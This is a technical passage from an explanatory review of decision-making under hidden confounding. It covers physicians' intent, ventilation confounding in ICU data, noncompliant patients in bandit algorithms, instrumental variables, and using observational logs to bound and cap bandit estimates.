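The researchers pair patients whose nine inputs are as similar as possible. They then swap the physicians' decisions within randomly chosen pairs, and repeat this many times. If physicians use only the nine inputs plus random variation, the real decisions should fit the patients' needs no better than the swapped ones. Suppose that in each of ten pairs, the physicians admitted one patient and sent the other home, and exactly one of the two turned out to need admission. If the physicians chose correctly in nine pairs, random swapping would do at least as well only about 1% of the time.

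Alur and colleagues found strong evidence that the physicians used information beyond the nine inputs, even though the score was arguably more accurate than their decisions. This is possible because a physician may notice something useful about a patient and still weigh the recorded facts badly. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), a follow-up, compares similar patients in a sample of 2,893 and calls the resulting evidence suggestive.

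The test treats the decision as a prediction and assumes that admission doesn't change the outcome. With an ordinary measure of error, it detects only hidden information that improves decisions. The intents of the gamblers in the greedy casino are very informative, but the gamblers would fail the test because they always lean towards the worse machine.

### Ventilation that appears to kill

A positive result doesn't reveal what the physicians know. Plečko and colleagues tried to find that out for mechanical ventilation in intensive care. They first estimated its effect on deaths in hospital, using three large databases (MIMIC-III, AUMCdb and SICdb) and adjusting for age, sex, physiological measurements and SOFA, a severity score from 0 to 24. The quantity they estimated was

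E[Y_1 | 1] − E[Y_0 | 1],

where Y is 1 if the patient dies and option 1 is ventilation. The first term is the death rate of ventilated patients, which is in the records. The second is the rate at which the same patients would have died without ventilation, and the researchers had to estimate it from unventilated patients with similar records.

The estimates were well above zero in all three databases, which would mean that ventilation increased deaths among the patients who received it. Plečko and colleagues consider this a near-certain sign of hidden confounding, since doctors usually ventilate patients for a good reason. Their argument depends on clinical judgement, because they had no randomised trial to compare with.

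In a hypothetical example of such an error, 100 ventilated and 100 unventilated patients have identical records, but 80 of the ventilated patients and 20 of the unventilated ones have laboured breathing, which nobody recorded. Patients with laboured breathing die 40% of the time if ventilated and 50% if not, while the others die 10% of the time either way. The death rates are then 34% with ventilation and 18% without, so ventilation appears to add 16 percentage points. In fact, 42% of the ventilated patients would have died without it, so it reduced their death rate by eight points.

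### Which patients to compare

Few doctors could list every unrecorded factor that affects both ventilation and survival. Plečko and colleagues propose showing a doctor two patients, one ventilated and one not, and asking the easier question of why the decisions differed.

If both patients have a SOFA score of 5, the score can't explain the difference. If the ventilated patient has a 5 and the other a 10, the score points the wrong way, and the doctor must have had some other reason. The researchers compare several ways to choose pairs:

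- *exact matching*, where both patients have the same recorded values
- *propensity matching*, where the records predict the same probability of ventilation for both
- *dominance*, where the ventilated patient is no sicker on any recorded measure
- random pairs of one ventilated and one unventilated patient, as a baseline

In their model of the interview, the doctor names one factor at random from all those where the ventilated patient scores higher. If N of these factors are hidden and D are recorded, the chance that the doctor names a hidden one is N/(N + D). With two hidden and three recorded differences, that chance is 40%. Exact matching and dominance reduce D to zero. Propensity matching makes suitable pairs much easier to find but leaves many recorded differences. With twelve continuous measures, the ventilated patient would still score higher on six, on average.

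Plečko and colleagues acknowledge that real doctors may not choose their explanations at random. For example, a doctor might always mention the most respectable reason and never the one that drove the decision.

### When a comparison exposes the missing factor

The method also requires that the ventilated patient in a pair tends to have more of the hidden problems. Plečko and colleagues prove that this holds for exact and propensity matching if no hidden problem makes treatment less likely and if hidden problems tend to occur together among patients with the same records.

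They show what can happen without the second condition. Suppose nearly every patient has exactly one of two hidden problems, and doctors respond only to the first, treating 90% of patients who have it and 10% of the rest. The second problem is then present in 88% of untreated patients and only 12% of treated ones, so it looks like a reason to withhold treatment even though the doctors ignored it.

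Dominance also requires that hidden severity doesn't follow recorded severity too closely. Otherwise, a ventilated patient whose records look healthier may well be healthier in other ways too. In one of the paper's examples, only 18% of these healthier-looking treated patients have the hidden problem, compared with 87% of the sicker-looking untreated patients.

To compare the selection methods, the researchers took twelve recorded variables from MIMIC-III and used ten conditions mentioned in clinical notes as the hidden factors. They simulated the treatment decisions and deaths. Exact matching and dominance exposed a hidden factor most often, and random pairs least often. These success rates assume a respondent who notices every relevant difference, so they provide little evidence of how well doctors can explain their decisions.

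### Clinical notes in place of physicians

In their test on real treatment decisions, Plečko and colleagues used clinical notes from MIMIC-III as a proxy for what the physicians knew, and did not interview any physicians. They trained one model to predict ventilation from the recorded measurements and another from the measurements and the notes. They used the first model to select 2,000 pairs by propensity matching, with no patient appearing more than three times.

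For each medical concept in the ventilated patient's notes but not in the other patient's, they deleted every mention of it and ran the second model again. If the predicted probability of ventilation fell by more than one percentage point, they counted the concept as a candidate confounder.

They judged 17 of the 20 most frequent candidates to be clinically plausible. Eight of these concern the lungs or breathing, such as fluid around the lungs, pneumonia and low oxygen. The other nine relate to infection and inflammation, bleeding and injury, or heart disease. The remaining three candidates are swelling, pain and nausea, which are common in many illnesses.

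A plausible list is weaker evidence than it may seem. The deletion step checks whether a concept helps predict ventilation, but a confounder must also affect survival. Pneumonia and collapsed lungs can also be complications of ventilation, so it matters whether the note predates the decision. The software that extracts concepts can also make mistakes. The ten conditions in the simulated test include Bloom syndrome, an extremely rare inherited disorder, perhaps because the software misread "BS", a common abbreviation for breath or bowel sounds.

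The researchers then estimated the effect of ventilation again, adding the candidates to the recorded measurements. The paper shows the results as a graph:

| Adjustment | Estimated effect on deaths |
|---|---|
| Recorded measurements only | Well above zero |
| Adding lung and infection concepts | Slightly lower |
| Adding bleeding, injury and heart concepts as well | Higher again |

None of the changes was statistically significant, and ventilation still appeared to kill patients. Plečko and colleagues suspect the notes are too incomplete, because even highly relevant conditions appear in only a minority of patients' notes.

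Suppose doctors in the invented example record laboured breathing for only a quarter of the patients who have it. Adjusting for the notes then reduces the apparent harm from 16 percentage points to about 11, although the true effect is an eight-point benefit. The adjustment falls short because most patients with laboured breathing remain in the group without a note, mixed with healthier patients.

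Notes have worked better in cancer care. In *Uncovering interpretable potential confounders in electronic medical records*, Zeng, Gensheimer and colleagues (2022) studied 1,822 patients with prostate cancer and 749 with early lung cancer. They selected words from the notes that helped predict both treatment and survival, a stricter requirement than the deletion step in the ventilation study. Adjusting for these words moved the estimated differences between treatments towards the results of randomised trials. The prostate trial had 1,643 men and found no significant difference in deaths between surgery, radiation and monitoring. The lung benchmark is much weaker because it came from only 58 patients.

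### Using intent without knowing its causes

Plečko and colleagues use intent to discover its causes, so that hospitals can record them. The intent-based rule uses intent directly and does not require identifying those causes.

Once a hospital records a cause such as laboured breathing for every patient, a system can use it from then on without consulting a doctor. The system may also learn more from the recorded cause than from the doctor's intent, as with wealth in the earlier prescribing example.

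But people can supply the causes only if they know them. Plečko and colleagues warn that explanations may miss the true confounders when doctors rely on tacit or subconscious cues. Bareinboim and colleagues needed no explanations from their gamblers, who did not know what swayed them. The pair method would also fail in the greedy casino for another reason: half the gamblers heading for each machine are drunk, so comparing pairs would not reveal that drink matters. The intent-based rule still works there.

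To use intent directly, the learner must know how people do on an option they did not intend to take. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) identifies this as the hard quantity to estimate. In intensive care, a trial to help measure it might have to withhold ventilation from patients whose doctors think they need it. The pair method leaves all treatment decisions to the doctors, which is a strong reason to try it there. But nobody can tell when the list of confounders is complete, and Plečko and colleagues do not guarantee that adjusting for the factors they find removes the bias.

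### What counts as a person's intent

Both approaches require data on what people meant to do. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) assumes that outside experiments, patients receive the treatment that they or their doctors want, "there being no reason to do otherwise". This assumption can fail in intensive care, where a doctor may want to ventilate a patient when no ventilator is free or the family refuses. The records then show the treatment given but not the one the doctor intended, so a learner can't safely copy them into its intent-specific averages.

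Asking people directly can also affect what they report. In *A double-slit experiment with human subjects*, Duffy and Loch-Temzelides asked a large pool of online participants the same question twice and found that the second answers could differ significantly from the first. A system that asks for an intent and later for a final choice may therefore record a change that was not caused by new information.

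Occasional mistakes in reporting are tolerable. If one gambler in ten in the greedy casino named the wrong machine, reversing the stated intent would win 42% of the time instead of 45%, still well above the 30% from always playing the same machine. Old records would be a slightly less accurate guide to the results of following the stated intent, which would win 18% of the time rather than the recorded 15%. Mistakes that depend on the hidden factors could be more harmful, for example if drunk gamblers misreported more often than sober ones.

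There is little evidence from human subjects on the intent-based rule itself. The abstract of Forney's dissertation, *A Framework for Empirical Counterfactuals, or For All Intents, a Purpose*, reports that human-subject and simulation experiments both support the rule, but gives no figures. Willey and Forney (2025), in *AI Recommendations Impaired Performance in a Confounded Decision-Making Task*, gave people a word-association task with a hidden confounder. Participants differed in how well they could identify and work around the confounder, and recommendations presented as coming from an AI made performance worse. Investigators should probably ask for a person's own intent before showing any recommendation.

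### How first choices change under correction

Stensrud and colleagues worried that doctors might decide differently once an algorithm started using their intentions. Researchers can study this kind of reaction in sport, where officials make a first call that a machine may then overrule, and cameras record the right call.

In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared 109 professional tennis matches from before players could challenge calls using the Hawk-Eye camera system with 589 from afterwards. Before the change, officials wrongly called "in" on about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. With review, that rate rose by 8.6 percentage points, while the rate of wrong "out" calls for balls just inside the line fell by 4.1 points. Almog and colleagues suggest that officials were avoiding wrong "out" calls because these are more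 awkward. They stop play, and after reversing one the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it.

If equal numbers of balls landed on each side of the line, these figures imply that a close "in" call was right about 71% of the time before review was introduced and 66% afterwards. A learner that relied on the old figure would give "in" calls too much weight, even though the officials' overall accuracy within 100 mm of the line had not measurably worsened.

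Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, so other changes may have contributed. When the researchers compared only tournaments they had observed both with and without review, the difference between the changes on the two sides of the line shrank from 14.5 to 10.2 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. However, they also found that after a reversal, officials made later close calls in the same match in the direction that would avoid the same mistake.

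Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, found a similar short-term reaction in Major League Baseball, which introduced automated review of umpires' ball and strike calls in 2026. They analysed 4,114,256 pitches from 2015 to 2026 and 8,447 challenges from the 2026 season, of which 53.6% succeeded. Umpires temporarily adjusted their calls near the part of the strike zone where the system had corrected them, but the adjustment did not consistently last into the next game. Their calls in 2026 were also closer to the automated zone than expected from earlier trends. The league changed the definition of the zone at the same time, so review may not be the only cause.

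These studies also show why a doctor's answer to a questionnaire may differ from their decision at the bedside. The officials changed their calls when the personal consequences of certain mistakes changed, and answering a questionnaire has almost none of the consequences of a real decision. The blinded panel that Forney and Bareinboim proposed for trials keeps doctors from reacting to being corrected, but a system in daily use can't hide its decisions. It would have to keep collecting data on how patients do under each treatment, grouped by the doctor's stated intent, and give less weight to data from before the doctors knew that it could overrule them.

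## Patients who do not follow the recommended treatment

In the casinos and clinics described so far, a person forms an intent and the algorithm makes the final choice. But in many health services, an app or a trial recommends a treatment and the patient decides whether to take it. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi, 2016) cites an estimate that about half of people with chronic illnesses do not take their prescribed medicines.

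In this setting, hidden factors come in after the recommendation. The algorithm draws the recommendation at random, independently of the patient's health, but the patient's decision to follow it may depend on their health. The algorithm observes the recommendation, the treatment taken and the result. Unlike an intent recorded before the recommendation, this information arrives too late to help the patient who supplied it, but it can improve the advice for the next patient.

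### Which treatment gets the credit

If a patient who was told to take treatment 0 takes treatment 1 and recovers, the algorithm has to decide which treatment's count to update. Della Penna and colleagues compare three rules:

- *Chosen* credits the treatment that the algorithm recommended.
- *Actual* credits the treatment that the patient took.
- *Comply* credits a treatment only if the algorithm recommended it and the patient took it, and ignores all other results.

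A constructed example shows how far apart the rules can be. Nobody records how severe each patient's illness is.

| | Severe (half of patients) | Mild (half of patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Always take treatment 1 | Follow the recommendation |
| Recovery on treatment 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Recovery on treatment 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

If a clinic could enforce treatments, 60% of all patients would recover on treatment 1 and 55% on treatment 0, so the true average effect of treatment 1 is +0.05.

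Suppose the algorithm randomly recommends treatment 0 to 200 patients and treatment 1 to another 200. Among those told to take treatment 0, the 100 severe patients take treatment 1 instead, and 40 of them recover. The 100 mild patients comply, and 90 of them recover. All 200 patients told to take treatment 1 comply, and 40 severe and 80 mild patients recover.

| Rule | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Apparent effect of treatment 1 |
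|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 130/200 = 65% | 120/200 = 60% | −0.05 |
| Actual | 90/100 = 90% | 160/300 = 53% | −0.37 |
| Comply | 90/100 = 90% | 120/200 = 60% | −0.30 |

All three estimates have the wrong sign. Actual makes treatment 0 look excellent because no severe patient ever takes it. Comply drops the severe patients who ignored the advice to take treatment 0, but keeps those who were told to take treatment 1. Chosen compares two similar groups, but half the patients in both groups took the same treatment.

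All three rules correctly choose to recommend treatment 0 in this example, since recommending it cures 65% of patients and recommending treatment 1 cures 60%. Only Chosen can be relied on to find the better recommendation in general. The recommendation is the algorithm's own action, so under Chosen the problem is an ordinary bandit and the usual regret guarantees hold.

Della Penna and colleagues show how the other two rules, Actual and Comply, can fail. In their simulation, half the patients are rich and always take a harmful treatment, which lowers their chance of a good outcome from 1 to 0.75. The other half are poor and take it only when told to, which lowers their chance from 0.50 to 0.25. Recommending no treatment gives good outcomes to 62.5% of patients, compared with 50% for recommending the treatment. When both recommendations are made equally often, Actual estimates a good-outcome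 rate of 58% for the treatment and 50% for no treatment, because the healthier rich patients all take the treatment. Comply's estimate is 50% for both, so it doesn't favor the better recommendation. Both rules performed much worse than Chosen over 10,000 simulated patients.

Actual can still be useful when a treatment works equally well for everyone. Suppose 80% of people recover with a treatment and 40% without it, but a quarter always take it, a quarter never do, and the rest follow the recommendation. Actual compares patients by the treatment they took, so it measures the full 40-point gap. Chosen compares them by the treatment they were recommended, so it measures recovery rates of 70% and 50%. That gap is half the true size, so Chosen needs roughly four times as many patients to detect it.

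To get some of this speed without the risk, Della Penna and colleagues run three learners side by side, one for each rule, and let a fourth bandit learn which to follow. The regret of this hierarchical method against the best fixed recommendation grows no faster than √T, apart from a factor that depends on the number of treatments. Their second method adds a Thompson sampler that uses Chosen. The sampler makes two draws for each patient. If they agree, the method follows the sampler; otherwise, it follows the hierarchical method. If the sampler picks a wrong recommendation with probability p, its two draws differ with probability at most 2p. As the sampler learns, p shrinks, so the second method rarely follows the hierarchical one, and its regret still grows only with log T.

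The researchers tested both hybrid methods on data from the International Stroke Trial, which gave aspirin, heparin, both or neither to more than 19,000 patients. In simulated trials of 10,000 patients, the hierarchical hybrid saved 9.2 more lives than random assignment, the other hybrid 8.9, and ordinary Thompson sampling 7.9. The 95% confidence intervals for the second hybrid (8.1 to 9.7) and Thompson sampling (7.2 to 8.7) overlap, so the evidence that this hybrid is better is weak. Actual did better than either hybrid on these data, although it has no guarantee. The researchers had to guess some of the treatments patients took. In the aspirin comparison, they assumed that patients who did not comply had taken the opposite treatment.

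### The recommendation as an instrument

In the constructed example, Chosen's estimate of −0.05 is diluted because the recommendation changes the treatment of only half the patients. Uptake of treatment 1 is 50% when the algorithm recommends treatment 0 and 100% when it recommends treatment 1. Dividing the change in recovery by the change in uptake gives

−0.05 / 0.5 = −0.10,

which is the effect of treatment 1 on the mild patients (0.80 − 0.90).

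This works because the severe patients contribute 40 recoveries to each group, so they cancel out. The difference of ten recoveries comes entirely from the 100 mild patients in each group, so the recovery rates of mild patients differ by 10/100, or 0.10.

A random push of this kind is an *instrumental variable*, or instrument. The people whose treatment follows the push are *compliers*, and the ratio estimates the effect among compliers. Imbens and Angrist (1994) called it the local average treatment effect. Oprescu, Cho and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Adaptive Experimentation with Non-Compliance*, list three standard assumptions about the instrument:

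- *Relevance*: the recommendation changes which treatment people take.
- *Independence*: the recommendation is unrelated to the hidden factors, which randomisation ensures.
- *Exclusion*: the recommendation affects the outcome only through the treatment taken. This fails if, for example, nurses check more often on patients who were told to take treatment 1.

The ratio also requires that nobody does the opposite of what they are told. *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies* calls such people defiers. Suppose 60% of patients comply and the treatment raises their chance of recovery by 0.1, 30% defy and it would raise theirs by 0.3, and 10% always take it. Recommending the treatment raises the overall recovery rate by 0.06 through the compliers but lowers it by 0.09 through the defiers. Uptake rises by 0.3, so the ratio is −0.03/0.3 = −0.10, even though the treatment helps everyone.

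A weak instrument makes the estimate sensitive to small errors. If the recommendation raises uptake by only two percentage points, an error of one percentage point in the difference in recovery rates moves the estimated treatment effect by 50 percentage points.

Even a perfect estimate of the effect among compliers does not determine the average effect in the whole population. No severe patient takes treatment 0, so the data don't show how severe patients would do on it. Their recovery rate on it could be anything from 0 to 1, so the average effect of treatment 1 could be anywhere between +0.15 and −0.35. To get a single number, Oprescu and colleagues also assume *unconfounded compliance*, meaning that among people with the same recorded features, the benefit of a treatment is unrelated to whether they comply. Here, that assumption would extend the compliers' effect of −0.10 to everyone,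 which is wrong because treatment 1 helps severe patients. *Elucidating some common biases in randomized controlled trials using directed acyclic graphs* warns of this kind of reversal, in which the effect of assignment and the total effect of treatment have opposite signs.

### The best recommendation and the best enforced treatment

In the example, a clinic that could enforce one treatment on everybody should choose treatment 1, which cures 60% of patients. If the clinic can only recommend a treatment, it should recommend treatment 0. This cures 65%, because severe patients ignore the recommendation and take treatment 1, which works better for them. A doctor who could see each patient's severity and enforce the better treatment would achieve the same cure rate.

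*What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* (Della Penna, 2026) gives an extreme example. A clinician can see which of two treatments will work for each patient, but the algorithm doesn't have this information. One of the algorithm's recommendations leaves the decision to the clinician, so every patient recovers. If the algorithm enforced the same treatment for everyone, only half would recover.

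Patients' own choices can also make things worse. In the earlier example of rich and poor patients, 75% would have a good outcome if none were treated, compared with 62.5% under the best recommendation. Della Penna therefore argues that researchers should decide on their target before they choose an algorithm. Current patients may care most about the best recommendation, while someone redesigning the service may want to know the best treatment.

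Even when a person may not follow the advice, the best advice can be the same as the best policy under full compliance. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes one such case, in which a person, by chance, either follows the algorithm through a whole series of decisions or ignores it throughout. The best advice is then the same however likely the person is to follow it.

Della Penna and colleagues object to the intent-based rule because overruling a patient or doctor in a clinic is often impossible or unethical, so the data the rule needs may not be available. For example, nobody can learn that only 20% of the severe patients recover on treatment 0 unless some of them take it, and none of them will in a trial that respects their choices.

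This is a strong objection to enforcing the rule, but it does not rule out a weaker version. A learner could note each patient's intent, recommend a treatment without enforcing it, and use Chosen to keep separate counts for each intent. This would find the best recommendation for each intent but not the best treatment, because some patients would not follow the recommendation.

### Thompson sampling with a model of compliance

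In *Thompson Sampling for Noncompliant Bandits*, Stirn and Jebara give the algorithm an explicit model of what happens after a recommendation. It keeps a Beta distribution for each treatment's success rate, updated according to the treatment taken. For each recommendation, it also keeps a Dirichlet distribution, a generalisation of the Beta distribution to several options, over the treatments that people take in response. In each round, it draws a success rate μ_a for every treatment and a set of compliance probabilities, and recommends the z with the highest value of

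Σ_a P(take a | recommend z) · μ_a.

With two treatments, ignoring non-compliance provably never improves the standard regret bound for Thompson sampling. Suppose the treatments succeed 75% and 25% of the time, and 30% of people do the opposite of what they are told. The two recommendations then succeed 60% and 40% of the time, so they are harder to tell apart, and the main term of the bound becomes about 2.7 times as large. With more than two treatments, non-compliance can raise or lower the bound.

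Stirn and Jebara also consider the case where nobody observes which treatment people took. The algorithm then has to infer both compliance and the treatments' success rates from the results of its recommendations, but different combinations can produce the same results. If the two recommendations succeed 60% and 40% of the time, the population could be the one just described, or one where everyone complies and the treatments themselves succeed at those rates. This ambiguity does not affect which treatment to recommend if the algorithm correctly estimates how often each recommendation succeeds. However, after a few unlucky results, its approximate calculations can produce overconfident estimates that make it stop exploring. To reduce this risk, they tried a delayed start, in which the algorithm recommends at random until it has 40 results for each type of patient.

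Their simulations used two recorded types of patient and two treatments. Regret here is relative to the best recommendation.

| Method (mean regret) | All comply | All do the opposite | Most comply | Most do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.18 | 11.23 | 24.58 | 19.53 |
| Comply rule | 11.47 | 398.5 | 4.62 | 233.6 |
| Observed compliance | 10.49 | 11.92 | 5.56 | 5.68 |
| Unobserved compliance | 5.49 | 6.24 | 32.39 | 28.36 |
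| Unobserved, delayed start | 16.63 | 17.16 | 14.18 | 18.85 |

The standard method works even when patients always do the opposite of what is recommended, because it learns to recommend the worse treatment. Comply has no usable data in that case. When most patients comply, the method for unobserved compliance has a median regret of 6.18 but a mean of 32.39, so a minority of very bad runs must account for the high mean. The delayed start cuts the mean by more than half.

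Stirn and Jebara also simulated the stroke trial with all six combinations of aspirin and heparin dose, using 20,000 patients per run. The method with observed compliance produced the most survivors and the most full recoveries. Between 88% and 98% of patients in each group had taken the assigned treatment, so there was little non-compliance to correct.

The model assumes that success depends on the treatment taken and not on who takes it, so it has no unobserved confounder. If treatment and no treatment were recommended equally often in the example of rich and poor patients, the model would estimate success rates of 58% with the harmful treatment and 50% without. It would then favor recommending the treatment, the same mistake that Actual makes. Neither the table nor the stroke simulation could have revealed this weakness, because the simulated outcomes follow the same assumption.

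### Regret when nobody can enforce a treatment

When patients' treatments can differ from the recommended ones, "the best option" and "regret" each have several meanings. *Instrument-Armed Bandits* (Kallus, 2017) defines four versions of regret, which give the following average losses per patient in the constructed example.

| Type of regret | Benchmark | Always recommend 0 | Always recommend 1 |
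|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-to-treat | Best single recommendation | 0 | 0.05 |
| Static treatment | Best single treatment, enforced | −0.05 | 0 |
| Latent-class | Best treatment for each compliance type | 0 | 0.05 |
| Compliers' | Best treatment for compliers, counting only them | 0 | 0.05 |

("Intent" in the first name means the experimenter's plan for the patient, not the patient's own inclination.)

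Kallus rejects static regret because it can be negative, and latent-class regret because in many settings it grows in proportion to the number of patients under any algorithm. For clinical trials, Kallus prefers compliers' regret, because compliers are the only people the trial can be sure of influencing, and everybody might comply once there is good evidence for a treatment.

The constructed example shows a danger in that last argument. Treatment 0 is best for compliers, but if the severe patients also took it because of the evidence, their recovery rate would fall from 40% to 20% and the overall rate from 65% to 55%.

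Kallus proves that, with two treatments and no defiers, compliers' regret equals intent-to-treat regret, so an ordinary bandit that uses Chosen minimises both. With three treatments, the two kinds of regret can conflict. In one of Kallus's examples, five eighths of patients comply and score 1, −1 and 0 on treatments 1, 2 and 3. The rest score −4, 0 and −2. They take treatment 1 when told to take 1 or 2, and treatment 2 when told to take 3. The best recommendation is treatment 3, with an average score of 0, because it leads the non-compliers to take treatment 2, which is best for them. But each complier loses a point by not getting treatment 1. In such a case, no algorithm can keep both kinds of regret growing more slowly than the number of patients.

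To find the best treatment for compliers, Kallus assumes *homogeneity*, which means that the average difference between any two treatments is the same for every compliance type. The average result g_z of recommending z is then a blend of the treatment averages μ_x:

g_z = Σ_x P(take x | recommend z) · μ_x.

The algorithm can estimate g and the compliance probabilities, and solve for μ. Two of Kallus's algorithms do this while continuing to try every recommendation occasionally, and their expected compliers' regret is at most

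p · Σ_x (μ* − μ_x) · log(T)/α + C,

where p is the share of compliers, μ* is the best treatment's average, C is a constant and α sets how rarely the algorithm explores. The bound holds only if α is small enough, and the limit depends on the compliance probabilities and on the gaps between treatments, which nobody knows in advance. A third version estimates a suitable α as it goes. It did well in a single simulated run but has no guarantee.

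Under homogeneity, sicker patients can be less compliant, but they cannot need a different treatment. This excludes the cases where the intent-based rule is most useful. In the constructed example, the equations 0.65 = 0.5·μ_0 + 0.5·μ_1 and 0.60 = μ_1 give treatment 0 an average of 0.70, but the true average is 0.55.

Della Vecchia and Basu (2023), in *Stochastic Online Instrumental Variable Regression*, extend instruments to bandits whose options have numerical features, such as prices. Their algorithm's regret grows roughly with √T, but they assume these features have the same linear effect throughout.

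### Refusing to answer when the instrument is weak

Della Penna's 2026 algorithm, BRACE, lets the user choose between finding the best recommendation and finding the best treatment. It makes recommendations at random in phases of doubling length. After each phase, it calculates a confidence interval for every policy, and it stops when one policy's lower limit is above the upper limits of all the others.

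For the best recommendation, this requires no homogeneity. If the best policy leads the runner-up by Δ, there are K options and the rarest type of patient makes up a share ν of the population, BRACE needs on the order of

K / (ν · Δ²)

rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. With high probability it then commits to the right policy, and its regret stops growing.

To find the best treatment, BRACE assumes homogeneity and solves the same equations as Kallus, but only after checking that this will not magnify errors in the estimated compliance probabilities too much. If the check fails, it returns the full range from 0 to 1 for the treatment's average. The number of rounds is also multiplied by L², where L measures how much solving the equations can magnify errors. L is 1 with full compliance and 3 with the compliance pattern of the constructed example, so finding the best treatment with that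 pattern would take roughly nine times as many patients as with full compliance, for the same lead.

Della Penna simulated several cases ten times each. In one with a weak instrument and nearly equal treatments, BRACE did not name a best treatment, while rival methods chose the wrong one in one to seven of the ten runs. One of Kallus's algorithms was wrong most often. When homogeneity failed, methods based on solving the equations chose a treatment with an average reward of 0.45, although the best recommendation averaged 0.95. But BRACE's caution raises its regret when the problem is easy. In a case with a strong instrument, its regret for recommendations was 167, compared with about 1 for an upper-confidence-bound method that used Actual.

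All these methods assume that each recommendation affects only the current decision. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, study health apps that make daily recommendations to the same person, where being asked too often can be tiring and following the advice can become a habit. They model a patient's capacity to engage with treatment as a number that changes from day to day:

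next capacity = a · current capacity + effect of being asked + effect of complying + noise.

Higher capacity makes the patient more likely to comply. The UCB-BOLD algorithm learns these effects and plans ahead, for instance by asking less of a tired patient today. Its regret grows roughly with √T. The researchers tested it on synthetic patients modelled on data from a trial that aimed to reduce sitting at work. In the worst runs, its regret was between a third and a half of the next-best method's, although simpler methods were good enough for some types of patient. The regret guarantee requires the app to observe the patient's capacity fully every day, for example through self-reports, so the main factor behind non-compliance is no longer hidden.

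## Past records without stated intent: bounds and worst-case policies

Often the only data available is a log of what people chose and how it turned out, because nobody can interrupt people before they act or send them random recommendations. The log isn't enough to calculate an option's randomised average, but it does limit what that average can be, even if nothing is known about the hidden factors. These limits are often wide, so some researchers narrow them by assuming that hidden factors have only a moderate influence on people's choices.

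### What a log proves about each option

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. If everyone who avoided option a counts as one group, the blending formula for the randomised average becomes

E[Y_a] = P(X=a) · E[Y | X=a] + P(X≠a) · E[Y_a | X≠a].

The log supplies everything on the right except the last average, which is how well a would have worked for the people who avoided it. That average could be anything from 0 to 1. If every reward is a win or a loss, the first product is simply the share of all people who chose a and won, so

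P(Y=1, X=a) ≤ E[Y_a] ≤ P(Y=1, X=a) + 1 − P(X=a).

Bareinboim and colleagues call these the natural bounds and credit them to Manski (1990). Nobody can narrow them using the log alone, because the log would be the same whether the true value were at the lower bound or the upper bound.

In the greedy casino, half the gamblers choose each machine, and 15% of each machine's players win. The lower bound on each machine's true win rate is 0.15 · 0.5 = 0.075, and the upper bound is 0.075 + 0.5 = 0.575. The true rate of 0.30 lies between them, but both machines have the same bounds, so a learner can't use the log to choose between them.

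The gap between the bounds equals the share of people who did not choose the option. More records make the estimate of each bound more precise but do not narrow the gap.

### Why the log alone never eliminates an option

Suppose 90% of the people in a log chose option a and 10% of those people won, while everyone else chose option b. The share who chose a and won is 0.09, and we don't know how the 0.10 who chose b would have done with a, so a's randomised average is between 0.09 and 0.19. Even if everyone who chose b won, the log would prove only that b's average is at least 0.10, which is below a's upper bound of 0.19.

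The same is true of any log. Everyone who chose b and won did not choose a, so they might have won on a too. The upper bound for a is therefore never below the lower bound for b. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Transfer Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, point out that a log of this kind can never rule out an option before the learner starts to play.

The learner can still rule out option a without trying it, once its own plays show that option b wins more than 19% of the time.

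### Capping a bandit's optimism

Upper-confidence-bound learning scores each option by its estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. Zhang and Bareinboim's idea, in the version that Bareinboim and colleagues set out in 2026 under the name UCB⁺, is to keep each score inside the bounds from the log:

capped score = min(max(ordinary score, lower bound), upper bound).

Suppose that in the example above, *b* wins 50% of the time and *a* wins 10%. The score for *a* cannot exceed 0.19. The score for *b* starts much higher and falls towards 0.50 as results come in, so the learner plays *b* practically every time. An ordinary learner of the same type would play *a* roughly 100 times in the first 10,000 rounds to establish that it is bad, and would win about 40 fewer times as a result.

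Let μ* be the best option's average, Δ_x the amount by which option x falls short of it, and r_x the upper bound for x. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the regret after T rounds is at most

8 · Σ log(T)/Δ_x + (1 + π²/3) · Σ Δ_x.

The first sum covers only the inferior options with r_x ≥ μ*, while the second covers all inferior options. With two options and a cap below μ*, the first sum disappears, and the total regret stays below about 4.3 · Δ however long the learner plays. If the cap is at or above μ*, the guarantee is the same as without a log.

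The original 2017 algorithm uses kl-UCB, a more refined score for win-or-lose rewards. Zhang and Bareinboim also capped Thompson sampling, by redrawing each random payout rate until it falls within the bounds, but had no regret guarantee for that version. In one of their simulations, the log shows a 10% win rate for option 0 and 30% for option 1. A hidden factor makes these rates badly misleading, and under randomised choice the averages are 66% and 36%. But 70% of people in the log chose option 1, and 30% of them won, which is 21% of everyone. Even if the other 30% of people would all have won with option 1, its average could be at most 21% + 30% = 51%, which is below option 0's 66%.

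| Use of the log | Regret with kl-UCB | Regret with Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Caps from the log | 0.47 | 1.14 |
| No log | 17.97 | 8.14 |
| Log copied as if it were a trial | 1,499.70 | 1,499.99 |

Each run lasted 5,000 rounds, and a wrong choice reduced the reward by 0.30 on average. Copying the log therefore led the learner to choose the worse option almost every time.

### When a cap is low enough to help

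The upper bound can also be written as 1 − P(Y=0, X=a), or one minus the share of all people who chose a and lost. The bound helps only if this share is greater than 1 − μ*. In the example with a 90% favourite, 81% of people chose a and lost, which is above the threshold of 50%. In the greedy casino, 42.5% of people chose each machine and lost, which is below the threshold of 70%.

Caps are therefore most useful for ruling out a popular option that fails for most of the people who choose it. If the best option wins half the time, a cap rules out another option only when more than half of all people chose that option and it failed for them. This can be true of at most one option. With ten equally popular options, no cap can be below 0.90.

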